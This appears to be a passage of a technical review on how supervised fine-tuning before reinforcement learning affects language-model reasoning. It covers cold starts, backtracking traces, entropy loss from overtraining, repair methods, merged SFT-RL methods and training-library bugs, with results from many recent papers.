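A program can reward an answer only if it can find it in the model's output. Rahman and colleagues began with instruction-tuned Llama models because the base versions did not reliably follow the format their training required. For a simple format, such as putting the final answer in a box, ordinary instruction tuning may be enough. Tool use is more demanding because the model has to write each request in an exact form and then use the result.

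In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to read documents, store facts in a database and answer questions by looking those facts up. When they skipped SFT, both the reward and the number of lookups collapsed, and the model answered from memory instead. Prompts written for the task and extra rewards for correct formatting did not prevent this.

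Fine-tuning first on 6,000 demonstrations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the problem. Reinforcement learning then raised the average score on four question-answering benchmarks from 36.2% to 41.3% for the smaller model, and from 36.8% to 46.6% for the larger. The full fine-tuning stage was not necessary, though. Checkpoints from early in fine-tuning started reinforcement learning with lower scores than later ones but finished at about the same level.

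In *VepAgent*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts what will happen next in a video. The model can call tools that retrieve extra frames or magnify part of the picture, but it called them less and less in preliminary experiments with direct reinforcement learning, so the researchers added SFT on about 4,000 traces. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 71.6% after SFT, then to 75.1% after reinforcement learning, and to 78.8% with the tools added. They did not report a score for reinforcement learning without SFT, so the cold start's effect on the final result is unknown.

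Chen and colleagues suspect that the material the tools return is too unlike the model's pretraining data. Another possible cause is the way GRPO works. If a model can answer some questions without a tool and its first tool calls are clumsy, attempts without calls will succeed more often. GRPO will then make calls rarer, and the model will get less and less practice at them. The groups do contain both successes and failures, but the reward pushes the model away from a skill that would have been useful later. A cold start would help by making the first calls good enough that attempts with them succeed about as often as attempts without them.

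An example in the prompt can sometimes serve part of the same purpose as supervised traces. As a baseline, Noonan and colleagues also trained Qwen3 with Search-R1, an existing method for teaching models to search ordinary text. With the original prompt, the model often reasoned at length without searching, so they added one example of a well-aimed search. The smaller model trained this way averaged 42.4%, about one percentage point above their own system.

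### Training that does not collapse

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a cold start can stabilize training without improving the result. The paper trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. At each step, the model must write a valid JSON command to search, store a fact or give the final answer.

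For the cold start, the researchers sampled 600 traces from the untrained model, keeping only those that had a correct answer, stored at least one fact properly and followed the format throughout. They compared the results across seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Starting point | Average score before RL | Average score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 34.9 | 51.2 |
| Cold start on 600 traces | 32.3 | 49.5 |

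The cold start lowered the score slightly at both stages. But direct reinforcement learning occasionally collapsed, and the model then wrote garbled commands that the program could not run. The researchers never saw a collapse after a cold start. The 51.2 presumably comes from a run that did not collapse, so a developer who can do only one run might reasonably accept a slightly lower score for a more dependable result.

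This is a fair counterexample to the view that imitation raises the success rate and so leads to a better model. But the model already succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to work. At a one-in-three success rate on each question, only about 9% of groups of six attempts, the size used here, would contain no correct answer. Because the model had written the traces itself, training on them could make its behaviour more regular but could not teach it methods it had never used.

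### Checking and backtracking

A trace can also show how to recover from a mistake. To find out how much of this is useful, Cai and colleagues built sets of traces with different numbers of backtracks. Each backtrack consists of a wrong turn, recognition of the error, and a return to the last valid step, where the solution resumes. A search program supplied the wrong turns for Countdown and Sudoku. For Arc-1D, in which the solver infers a rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, the researchers wrote candidate rules by hand, and a backtrack consisted of trying a wrong rule first.

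Three models were fine-tuned on each set and then trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy in percent for each number of backtracks per trace.

| Puzzle | Model | No backtracks | 1 backtrack | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
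| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

The best number of backtracks was zero for Arc-1D, one for Countdown, and five or ten for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. The Countdown result is strong because one backtrack beat zero by at least 20 points in all three models, and did so again by a smaller margin in a later test on the newer Qwen3.5-2B (47.6% against 35.2%). The general conclusion is less certain because it rests on three puzzles. On Sudoku, the smallest model scored 28.9% with five backtracks but zero with either one or ten, which looks more like unstable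 training than a smooth effect of the number of backtracks.

Longer outputs might explain part of the Countdown gain. The paper lists an average of 109 output tokens for the set without backtracks and 796 for the set with one backtrack. But the set with three backtracks averages 745 tokens and did much worse, so length can't be the whole explanation.

On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B also did worse with the cold start on flawless solutions (38.9%) than with reinforcement learning alone (47.9%). Training on only direct routes to the answer may prepare a model poorly for a puzzle that requires trial and error.

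Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends beyond puzzles. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite solutions from the MATH dataset so that each contained one error and a recovery. A model with half a billion parameters that started from the rewritten solutions scored 25.7% after training, compared with 20.8% when it started from the originals. They call this result preliminary.

Using phrases such as "let me re-check" is not enough to make a model's answers correct. Wei and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B already used such phrases before any reinforcement learning. Two models trained from it by reinforcement learning used them more often, but were slightly less accurate when they did (about 19%, against 20% for the original). This doesn't show that checking is useless, because a model may check more on the problems it finds hardest.

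Their controlled test is more informative. They trained one model on 10,000 correct traces containing these phrases and another on 10,000 chosen at random from the same teacher's output. The model trained on the random traces did better. They also made cold-start traces by joining a wrong response to a correct one with a sentence beginning "Wait". After reinforcement learning, the model trained on these traces scored 48.7, no better than the 48.8 from reinforcement learning alone.

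The two studies are compatible if the benefit comes from the recovery itself rather than the language that usually goes with it. The solver's traces return to a particular earlier step and continue correctly from there, whereas in the joined responses the model abandons a whole attempt and starts again without finding where it went wrong.

### How much the content of a trace matters

If a cold start mostly teaches format and habits, even traces with wrong answers should be of some use. Wei and colleagues found that training the 3-billion-parameter model only on such traces raised its score from 40.0 to 45.2 before reinforcement learning. That advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning, when the model averaged 48.3, compared with 48.8 for reinforcement learning alone. Cold starts using traces with correct answers led to a final average of 50.8, and those using unchecked traces led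 to 50.0.

Cai and colleagues got a similar result on their puzzles. Cold starts on incorrect self-generated traces helped or hurt on mostly the same tasks as cold starts on correct ones. They suggest that the layout of a trace gives the model a plan, which reinforcement learning can then correct.

However, each trace must match its question. When Cai and colleagues shuffled their best backtracking traces so that each question came with another question's trace and answer, reinforcement learning barely worked. On Countdown and Arc-1D, the reward rose slightly over 60 to 80 updates and then stopped improving. The shuffled traces kept the right format, but the model learned from them to write reasoning unconnected to the question. An incorrect trace for the right question still uses that question's numbers and addresses its task.

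Neither study shows that unsound reasoning is harmless, because both classed traces by their final answers. A trace with a wrong answer may still contain mostly good steps, and a trace may also reach the correct answer by luck.

### Reasoning that supports the answer

A model may learn more from some successes than from others, which the argument about reward leaves out. Rahman and colleagues found a case in which a model earned plenty of reward but learned little. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight mathematics problems, and it came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 updates. By then, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model with much more mathematics in its pretraining, took 302 updates to come that close to its own highest reward and gained 29.7 points.

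Llama's responses varied more from one another than Qwen's did. But among correct responses, a judge model rated Llama's reasoning as supporting the answer much less often than Qwen's. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorizing answers and writing reasoning that did not lead to them.

They then tested whether SFT before reinforcement learning could fix this. They took 43,500 mathematics problems and made two training sets. One contained full reasoning traces with correct final answers, and the other only the final solutions, with the traces removed. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on each set, and did the same with a copy that they had first pretrained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics. The instruction-tuned Llama served as a comparison. Each model then went through GRPO under three kinds of weak supervision:

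- only eight training problems;
- a full training set in which 70% of the stored answers were wrong;
- no stored answers, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own attempts.

The instruction-tuned model did not improve under any of the three conditions. SFT on final solutions led to modest gains only when the model had extra pretraining and trained on the set with wrong answers. SFT on full traces produced substantial gains with eight problems and with majority voting. It also slowed the rise of the training reward and increased the share of responses whose reasoning supported the answer. Combining it with extra pretraining gave the best results under all three conditions.

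This is good evidence that the traces themselves matter, since both sets used the same problems. However, the full traces also gave the model more text to learn from, about 1 billion training tokens compared with about 0.27 billion for the solutions. Rahman and colleagues reply that the models trained on solutions alone did poorly even with 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining, which makes the amount of text an unlikely explanation.

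Their claim that SFT on traces is "necessary" is based on narrower evidence, from one 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics under deliberately poor supervision. With thousands of problems and reliable answers, the same model might depend on the traces much less.

### New knowledge and skill

The Arc-1D result is the strongest sign that a cold start can teach a model something new. Reinforcement learning alone brought Qwen2.5-3B to 23.4%, while reinforcement learning after a cold start on traces without backtracking brought it to 90.1%. The traces showed the model how to apply hand-written transformation rules, a method it had rarely if ever found by itself. On Sudoku, traces without backtracking also raised the final score from zero to 14.4%, apparently by showing the model how to list the possible digits for each cell. These are narrow skills, though, and the programs that generated the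 traces were designed for these particular puzzles.

Some of what a model learns from traces carries over to other kinds of problem. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a study of image-and-text models, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two sets of traces about images and two sets of text-only mathematics. The textual sets substantially improved its reasoning about images as well as text. The researchers suspect that the existing image datasets were too simple to teach advanced reasoning. The textual traces can't have improved the model's perception of images, so they must have improved its reasoning about them.

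There is only modest evidence that a stronger teacher produces a better student. When Wei and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter teacher with one of 7 billion, the student's final average fell only from 50.8 to 50.0. They also report that higher scores after SFT correlate with higher scores after reinforcement learning. In their five main recipes, that correlation depends almost entirely on the one with the larger teacher. Among the other four, the recipe with the lowest score after SFT had the second-highest score after reinforcement learning.

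Pretraining can supply many of the things that supervised traces provide. R1-Zero needed no cold start, but its base model had already been trained on many reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-Math, which improved so much from training on eight problems, also had no cold start, but its pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of mathematics.

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a cold start helped more when the model had better pretraining. The ordinary Llama base model, trained on 43,500 traces, made modest gains with eight problems and with majority voting, and no meaningful gain when 70% of the answers were wrong. When the model had extra pretraining on mathematics before training on the same traces, the gains were much larger and appeared under all three conditions. The model seems to have learned from the traces how to use mathematics that it had learned elsewhere.

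## When supervised training weakens the reinforcement learning that follows

A cold start raises a model's success rate, and a higher score after SFT often leads to a higher score after reinforcement learning. But some models score higher after SFT, gain little from reinforcement learning and finish behind models that started lower. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such reversals between models that went through identical reinforcement learning. The usual explanation is that long SFT leaves a model with too little variety in its attempts.

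### Entropy and the variety of attempts

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next token in a trace, it is

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, t_{<i}) \, \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, t_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, a 90–10 split gives 0.33 and a 99–1 split gives 0.06. Researchers usually report the average over many tokens. That average is low even for a model that knows several ways to solve a problem, because most tokens in a trace, such as the rest of a word or a number copied from the line above, leave little choice.

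SFT tends to lower entropy. A model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the SFT loss with respect to the logit of token v is π(v) − 1 if v is the token in the example and π(v) otherwise, where π(v) is the model's probability for v. Training therefore raises the logit of the example's token and lowers all the others until the example's token has a probability of 1. If a dataset contains several different traces for a problem, their gradients conflict where the traces diverge, so some of the spread survives. If the model sees the same trace in every epoch, nothing in the loss stops the probability of each token in it from approaching 1.

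Two models with the same pass@1 can learn differently under GRPO. Suppose both score 50%, but one solves every problem half the time, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, practically every group from the first model contains both successes and failures. No group from the second model does, so it learns nothing. The difference would show in their pass@16, which is nearly 100% for the first model and 50% for the second.

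Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also moves a model away from its base. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared token probabilities before and after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT changed them throughout a response, while reinforcement learning changed only a small share and left those of most numbers and proof statements alone. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the model's score rose as it moved back towards the base model, which suggests to Fu and colleagues that SFT had moved it too far. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* attributes the loss of earlier knowledge mainly to tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, which are also the tokens on which SFT acts most strongly.

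### Two epochs against thirty-two

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show an extreme case of the loss of variety in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B on mathematics and saved checkpoints during training. The model has 4 billion parameters, and its pretraining text excludes the test problems. The table compares three of the checkpoints before reinforcement learning. The last column is the pass@1 score plus the gap they report between pass@k and pass@1.

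| Checkpoint | Training loss | Entropy | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

An entropy of 0.184 corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5%. At 0.024, the probabilities are about 99.6% and 0.4%. The model trained for 32 epochs is slightly better on a single attempt but solves fewer problems when given several attempts.

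After the same reinforcement learning, the 2-epoch model averaged 20.0 on five mathematics benchmarks, while the 32-epoch model averaged 17.5. On three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, the 2-epoch model averaged 14.1 and the 32-epoch model averaged 12.2. The 32-epoch model had larger gradients throughout the run, yet its parameters moved less and its reward rose less. *When RL Fails after SFT* calls this a loss of plasticity, meaning that reward can no longer reshape the model effectively.

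Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts that include correct solutions, so high entropy alone is not enough. The undertrained checkpoint has the highest entropy of the three but the lowest pass@k, because many of its varied attempts are wrong.

Thirty-two epochs is far more than the two to four that DeepSeek and Mistral used. The researchers also kept the learning rate constant, although it's common to lower it towards the end of a run. The experiment makes the mechanism easy to see but can't show how often ordinary SFT causes the same problem.

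### When a high score after SFT misleads

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied more ordinary settings on a much larger scale. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. Starting from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, they varied the SFT data, the number of epochs and the learning rate, then ran GRPO, measuring accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after it.

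In one set of experiments with Llama, a straight line fitted to the scores after SFT accounted for 43% of the variation in the final scores (a correlation of about 0.66). The SFT score was therefore a useful but incomplete predictor of the final score. Kang and colleagues identify two common choices that raise the score after SFT more than they help the final one.

Repeating the same examples during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can weaken the reinforcement learning that follows. Mistral's score after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two, and eight epochs were visibly worse than two. In a test with Llama on MATH-500, a model trained on more diverse examples without repetition was about 5 points behind one trained on repeated data before reinforcement learning, but about 6 points ahead afterward.

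Some repetition helped, though. In most experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them with the same SFT compute, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The second choice is training on short examples. Training on the shortest traces raised the score faster than training on randomly chosen ones, but the resulting models ended up clearly worse. Kang and colleagues explain that short traces resemble what the model already writes, so the model learns them easily but gains less of the reasoning that reinforcement learning can build on. This complicates the advice to keep SFT close to the model's own distribution, because traces that change the model very little may also do little to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

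Every SFT set greatly improved Qwen3-4B-Base's score before reinforcement learning, but most of them lowered its final score below what reinforcement learning alone achieved. The exceptions were a set of the longest traces and a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short ones, and the mixture gave the best final result. Qwen's pretraining may already have supplied much of what SFT normally adds, so that most of the sets mainly made its outputs less varied, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

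### Better predictors of the final score

Running reinforcement learning from every candidate takes a lot of compute. A single run in these experiments took up to five days on eight GPUs, so Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that a developer can make right after SFT.

One measure for comparing candidate models is the loss on held-out traces from the same dataset as the training examples. With more epochs, this loss eventually rises even while benchmark accuracy is still improving. This can happen because accuracy depends only on final answers, while the loss increases when the model gives a low probability to any token in the held-out trace. An overconfident model therefore has a high loss when the trace takes a different route from the one it predicted. If one candidate has both lower benchmark accuracy and a higher held-out loss than another, the developer can discard it.

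The other measurement is pass@k at a large k, in this case pass@64, which the researchers estimated from 256 responses per problem. The idea is that GRPO teaches a model to reliably find solutions it previously found only occasionally, so pass@64 before training should resemble pass@1 afterwards. The table shows how well each measurement ranked the SFT models by their final scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship.

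| What varied | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and amount of data | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and amount of data | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss doesn't apply to the last two rows because the models were trained on different kinds of traces, and no single held-out set would compare them all fairly. Pass@64 avoids that problem but takes far more compute to measure, especially when each response is thousands of tokens long.

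The researchers also tried to predict the final score by fitting a line to half of the models and testing it on the rest. When the choice of examples varied, pass@64 accounted for 92% of the variation in final score for Llama and 98% for Mistral. When the number of epochs and the amount of data varied, it accounted for only 57% for Mistral, compared with 79% for held-out loss and 29% for pass@1.

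These are strong results for such simple measurements, but each row of the table covers only about 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, all tested on mathematics. The final score is also the best result from at least four runs of reinforcement learning, so a starting point that often fails but sometimes does well would look good. Kang and colleagues omit Qwen3, the model for which the ordinary SFT score was least informative, from the table and present its results only as qualitative examples. The evidence for the two predictors therefore comes from models for which pass@1 was already a fairly good predictor.

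### A stronger start that stayed ahead

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reached a more favourable conclusion about strong SFT in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven sets of DeepSeek-R1 traces, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million samples, then trained two of the resulting models with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. The stronger model led by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and by 1.6 points after it. A third model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, started and finished near the weaker of the two.

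*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* concludes that a stronger SFT model remains stronger after successful reinforcement learning, although the gap narrows. The narrowing is easier to establish than the remaining lead of 1.6 points, which could be partly chance. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score averaged over 64 attempts, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point.

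The disagreement with Kang and colleagues is smaller than it looks, since they too found that better SFT scores usually go with better final scores. The two studies also made their strong models differently. Nvidia trained its stronger model on a larger dataset with more responses to each problem, which exposes the model to several ways to continue. The reversals Kang and colleagues found came mostly from repeating data or choosing short examples.

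Nvidia's researchers also repeated their data, and accuracy after SFT rose until about the fifth epoch. They suggest that some overfitting helps with long traces because of exposure bias, the mismatch between training on a teacher's tokens and generating from the model's own. But they did not compare reinforcement learning runs started from different epochs, so their result is compatible with the finding that Mistral's final score stopped improving after two epochs.

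Another difference is in the sampling temperature, the number that divides every logit before the model converts the logits into probabilities. Nvidia's researchers tried three temperatures from the same SFT model, in the second stage of a longer training schedule:

| Temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before training | Not applicable | 62.0 | 48.4 |
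| 0.6 | About 0.15 at first, always below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| 0.85 | From about 0.26 up to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 |
| 1.0 | From about 0.4 down to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 |

At a sampling temperature of 0.6, the model explored too little. At 1.0, it began with more varied outputs but earned less reward, and its entropy then fell. The researchers recommend choosing a temperature that keeps entropy, measured after temperature scaling, at around 0.3.

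Kang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for every model. Some of their overtrained models might have gained more at a higher temperature, but the benefit of raising it is limited. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 changes a 99.6% to 0.4% split between two tokens to about 97.5% to 2.5%. It also makes every unlikely token more likely, whether it begins a useful alternative or a mistake.

### Stopping earlier, token by token

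If long imitation removes variety, the obvious remedy is to stop sooner, but it is hard to know when. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* that the checkpoint with the highest accuracy often gave worse results after reinforcement learning than a more varied one. They attribute this to "distributional forgetting", where the model drifts too far from its base even before it overfits in the usual sense.

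They recommend tracking entropy and self-BLEU during SFT as measures of diversity. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of a model's responses overlaps, so a lower score means greater diversity. In their experiments, the checkpoints with the greatest diversity consistently led to better final results. Diversity could plausibly peak partway through SFT, since Fu and colleagues also observed that entropy rises briefly when SFT begins and then declines steadily.

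A single stopping point is a crude tool, however, because a model learns some parts of a trace much sooner than others. By the time it has learned an unfamiliar method, it may have become far too certain about routine algebra. Li and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary SFT loss with an adaptive early-stop loss (AESL). *Why the Best SFT Checkpoint May Hurt RL Performance*, a summary published by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, describes how it works:

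1. For each token in an example, the method checks the probability that the model already gives it. If that probability is high, the token gets less weight in the loss.
2. It also averages the model's confidence over the part of the trace that comes before the token. If the model already matches the example well up to that point, later tokens get less weight too.
3. Tokens that the model has not yet learned keep more of their weight, so training continues where there is still something to learn.

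According to the summary, a cold start with AESL led to better final results than ordinary SFT, reinforcement learning alone and other cold-start methods. The tests used two Qwen models and one Llama model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Two other remedies aim to preserve the base model's distribution by reducing the weight of certain tokens. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens* limits the influence of tokens that are improbable under the base model, on the assumption that unfamiliar tokens are the main danger. AESL instead reduces the weight of tokens that are likely under the model, where the main concern is excessive certainty.

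*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT* proposes PEAR, a method that also takes account of what the model would write by itself. According to the paper's lay summary, an example may contain a correct step that the model is unlikely to take when it solves problems alone. PEAR reweights the loss by importance sampling, a standard way to correct for data that come from a different distribution. In its basic form, the weight is a token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If those probabilities are 0.01 and 0.5, the weight is 0.02. PEAR can apply the weights to single tokens, blocks of tokens or whole traces, and it raised pass@8 on AIME 2025 by up to 30 points.

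Going too far in this direction is risky. A cold start is useful partly because it shows a model steps that it would rarely take, and those steps get the smallest weights. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, short, familiar examples led to poor final results, which suggests the same risk.

Changing the SFT data may avoid the trade-off. *Behavior Injection* adds examples of exploration to the data before reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues cite it as a case in which SFT led to a lower initial score but a higher final one. The Countdown result fits this approach, since training on traces with one backtrack each worked better than training on flawless solutions.

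### Repairing a model after too much SFT

For developers who have an overtrained model and no suitable earlier checkpoint, *When RL Fails after SFT* proposes a repair called Rejuvenation, to be applied between SFT and reinforcement learning.

It begins by averaging the overtrained model with its base, parameter by parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{fuse}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

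With α = 0.5, the model keeps half of every change that SFT made. This shrinks the largest changes most in absolute terms but preserves the overall direction of what the model learned.

The rest of the procedure looks for the parts of the network that contribute most to the excessive certainty:

1. Run the base model and the overtrained model on the same set of example responses, and find the positions where their entropies differ most.
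2. At each of these positions, estimate how much every neuron in the overtrained model contributes to the logit of the token in the example. For neurons that feed directly into the output, the researchers multiply the neuron's activation by its effect on that logit. For the others, they use an approximation from gradients.
3. Select the 1% of neurons with the largest positive contributions at each position, and combine these selections into one set.
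4. In the averaged model, return the weights of the selected neurons to their values in the base model.

The table shows average scores for EvoLM-4B over all eight benchmarks.

| Starting point | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The repair nearly halves the model's score before reinforcement learning, but the model then gains more from that training than either of the others. In this comparison, the best starting score led to the worst final result. Averaging with the base model accounts for most of the repair's benefit, since it reaches 17.0 without resetting any neurons. The reset adds only half a point, and the researchers chose its settings by comparing scores on these same benchmarks, so the extra step may not be worthwhile.

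The case for the repair is weaker on a larger model. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, in which a model handles simulated customer-service requests. After reinforcement learning, the moderately trained model averaged 53.8 over five benchmarks, the overtrained one 52.5 and the repaired one 53.9. On airline requests, the overtrained model scored highest at 19.9, compared with 16.1 for the moderately trained model and 17.5 for the repaired one. These figures give a developer with a moderately trained checkpoint little reason to prefer a repaired one.

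### Merging the two stages

Some researchers would rather not hand a model over from one stage to the other at all. Their methods train on a teacher's traces and on the model's own attempts at the same time. Fu and colleagues call theirs supervised reinforcement fine-tuning (SRFT). A training step works roughly like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts at a problem, and the trainer adds a trace from DeepSeek-R1 to the group.
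2. The trainer calculates advantages over the enlarged group. If all eight attempts fail and there is one teacher trace, that trace has an advantage of about +2.83 and each failed attempt about −0.35. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from the same eight attempts.
3. The model also imitates the teacher's trace with the usual SFT loss, multiplied by 0.5e^(−H), where H is the model's current entropy. A model that is uncertain therefore imitates less strongly.
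4. The trainer multiplies the loss on the model's own correct attempts by 0.1e^H. As entropy falls, this weight falls too, which slows the model's convergence on a few solutions. Wrong attempts keep their full weight.

Fu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 59.5 on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with SRFT, compared with 54.3 for SFT alone and 54.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Removing the entropy-based weight from imitation lowered the average by 4.0 points, and removing it from the correct attempts lowered the average by 2.9.

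Several related methods combine the signals differently. LUFFY puts teacher traces into GRPO's groups but has no separate imitation loss. ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT, using SFT for problems the model can't solve. HPT trains the model to imitate a trace when every attempt fails and uses GRPO otherwise. Prefix-RFT has the model continue from the first part of a teacher's solution. BREAD (2025) does the same with part of an expert solution, but only when the model's own attempts fail.

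All of these methods address a real weakness of the usual sequence, in which the model sees no teacher traces once reinforcement learning begins. It is unclear whether they work better. In Fu and colleagues' baseline, reinforcement learning improved the SFT model by only 0.2 points. Magistral Small gained 5.3 points on AIME 2024 from the same step, which suggests that the baseline may have been flawed.

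### What went wrong in the comparisons

Limozin, Durech and colleagues found two software bugs and a poor choice of settings (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch is too big for a GPU's memory, the software splits it into smaller parts, adds up their gradients and then updates the model once. To save more memory, it can also move the optimizer, which performs the update, to the CPU. In that setup, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradients from the first part and silently dropped those from the intermediate ones. The bug entered the code in September 2024 and affected several training programs built on DeepSpeed, including OpenRLHF, which was used to train LUFFY's SFT baseline.

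The other bug was in how programs averaged the loss. They averaged it within each part of a batch, then averaged the results, giving each part equal weight. If one part contains 1,000 response tokens and another 9,000, a token in the smaller part counts nine times as much as one in the larger.

When Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs, the average score after SFT on six benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 49.1 with the averaging fix alone, to 53.4 with the optimizer fix alone and to 54.0 with both. An independent program without either bug gave 53.8. The bugs had made SFT look worse than it was, but DeepSpeed's bug didn't affect the merged methods, because their developers ran them in a different program.

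SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason. Fu and colleagues trained it with a tenth of the learning rate used in the other studies and twice the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT with those settings, the average score was 48.3, compared with 53.8 with the usual settings.

They then compared the corrected sequence with five merged methods. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.

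| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 |

Qwen still averaged 55.6 after reinforcement learning was shortened from 500 steps to 50, with a higher learning rate. This took about 55% of LUFFY's compute and 41% of ReLIFT's.

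Llama had seen much less mathematics in pretraining than Qwen, and a separate cold start seems to matter a great deal for such a model. After SFT, its training reward in reinforcement learning started at about 60%. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, the reward started near zero and never passed 30%. Adding teacher traces to a group guarantees some signal, but the model learns from them slowly while most of its own attempts fail.

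The comparison is convincing evidence that the baselines were faulty, but it measures the size of the lead less exactly. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and took the other three methods' scores from the original papers. LUFFY's own paper reports 50.1 for Qwen, above the rerun's 46.3 but still well below 57.0. The published Llama scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT also come from a different prompt format. Outside mathematics, SRFT still leads on Qwen, scoring 62.5 on three benchmarks against 59.9 for the corrected sequence.

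The same bugs may have affected some of the evidence that SFT can go on too long. Kang and colleagues used the program Llama-Factory for SFT, as did *When RL Fails after SFT* for its 4-billion-parameter model. Limozin and colleagues found the averaging bug in that program, and the DeepSpeed bug would have affected it too if the optimizer was on the CPU. But those studies mostly compared SFT models with one another, so a bug that affected all of them is less likely to have reversed the results than one that affected only a baseline.

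None of the five papers tested merged training after proper SFT, since merged training was meant to replace the separate stages. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that the combination might still improve on reinforcement learning alone.

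## How teacher models write reasoning traces, with and without the answer

A teacher model usually writes the reasoning traces for a cold start. The developer typically has problems with known correct answers and can use those answers in two ways. In rejection sampling, the teacher attempts each problem without seeing the answer, and the developer keeps the traces that end in the correct one. In answer-conditioned generation, the developer shows the teacher the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.

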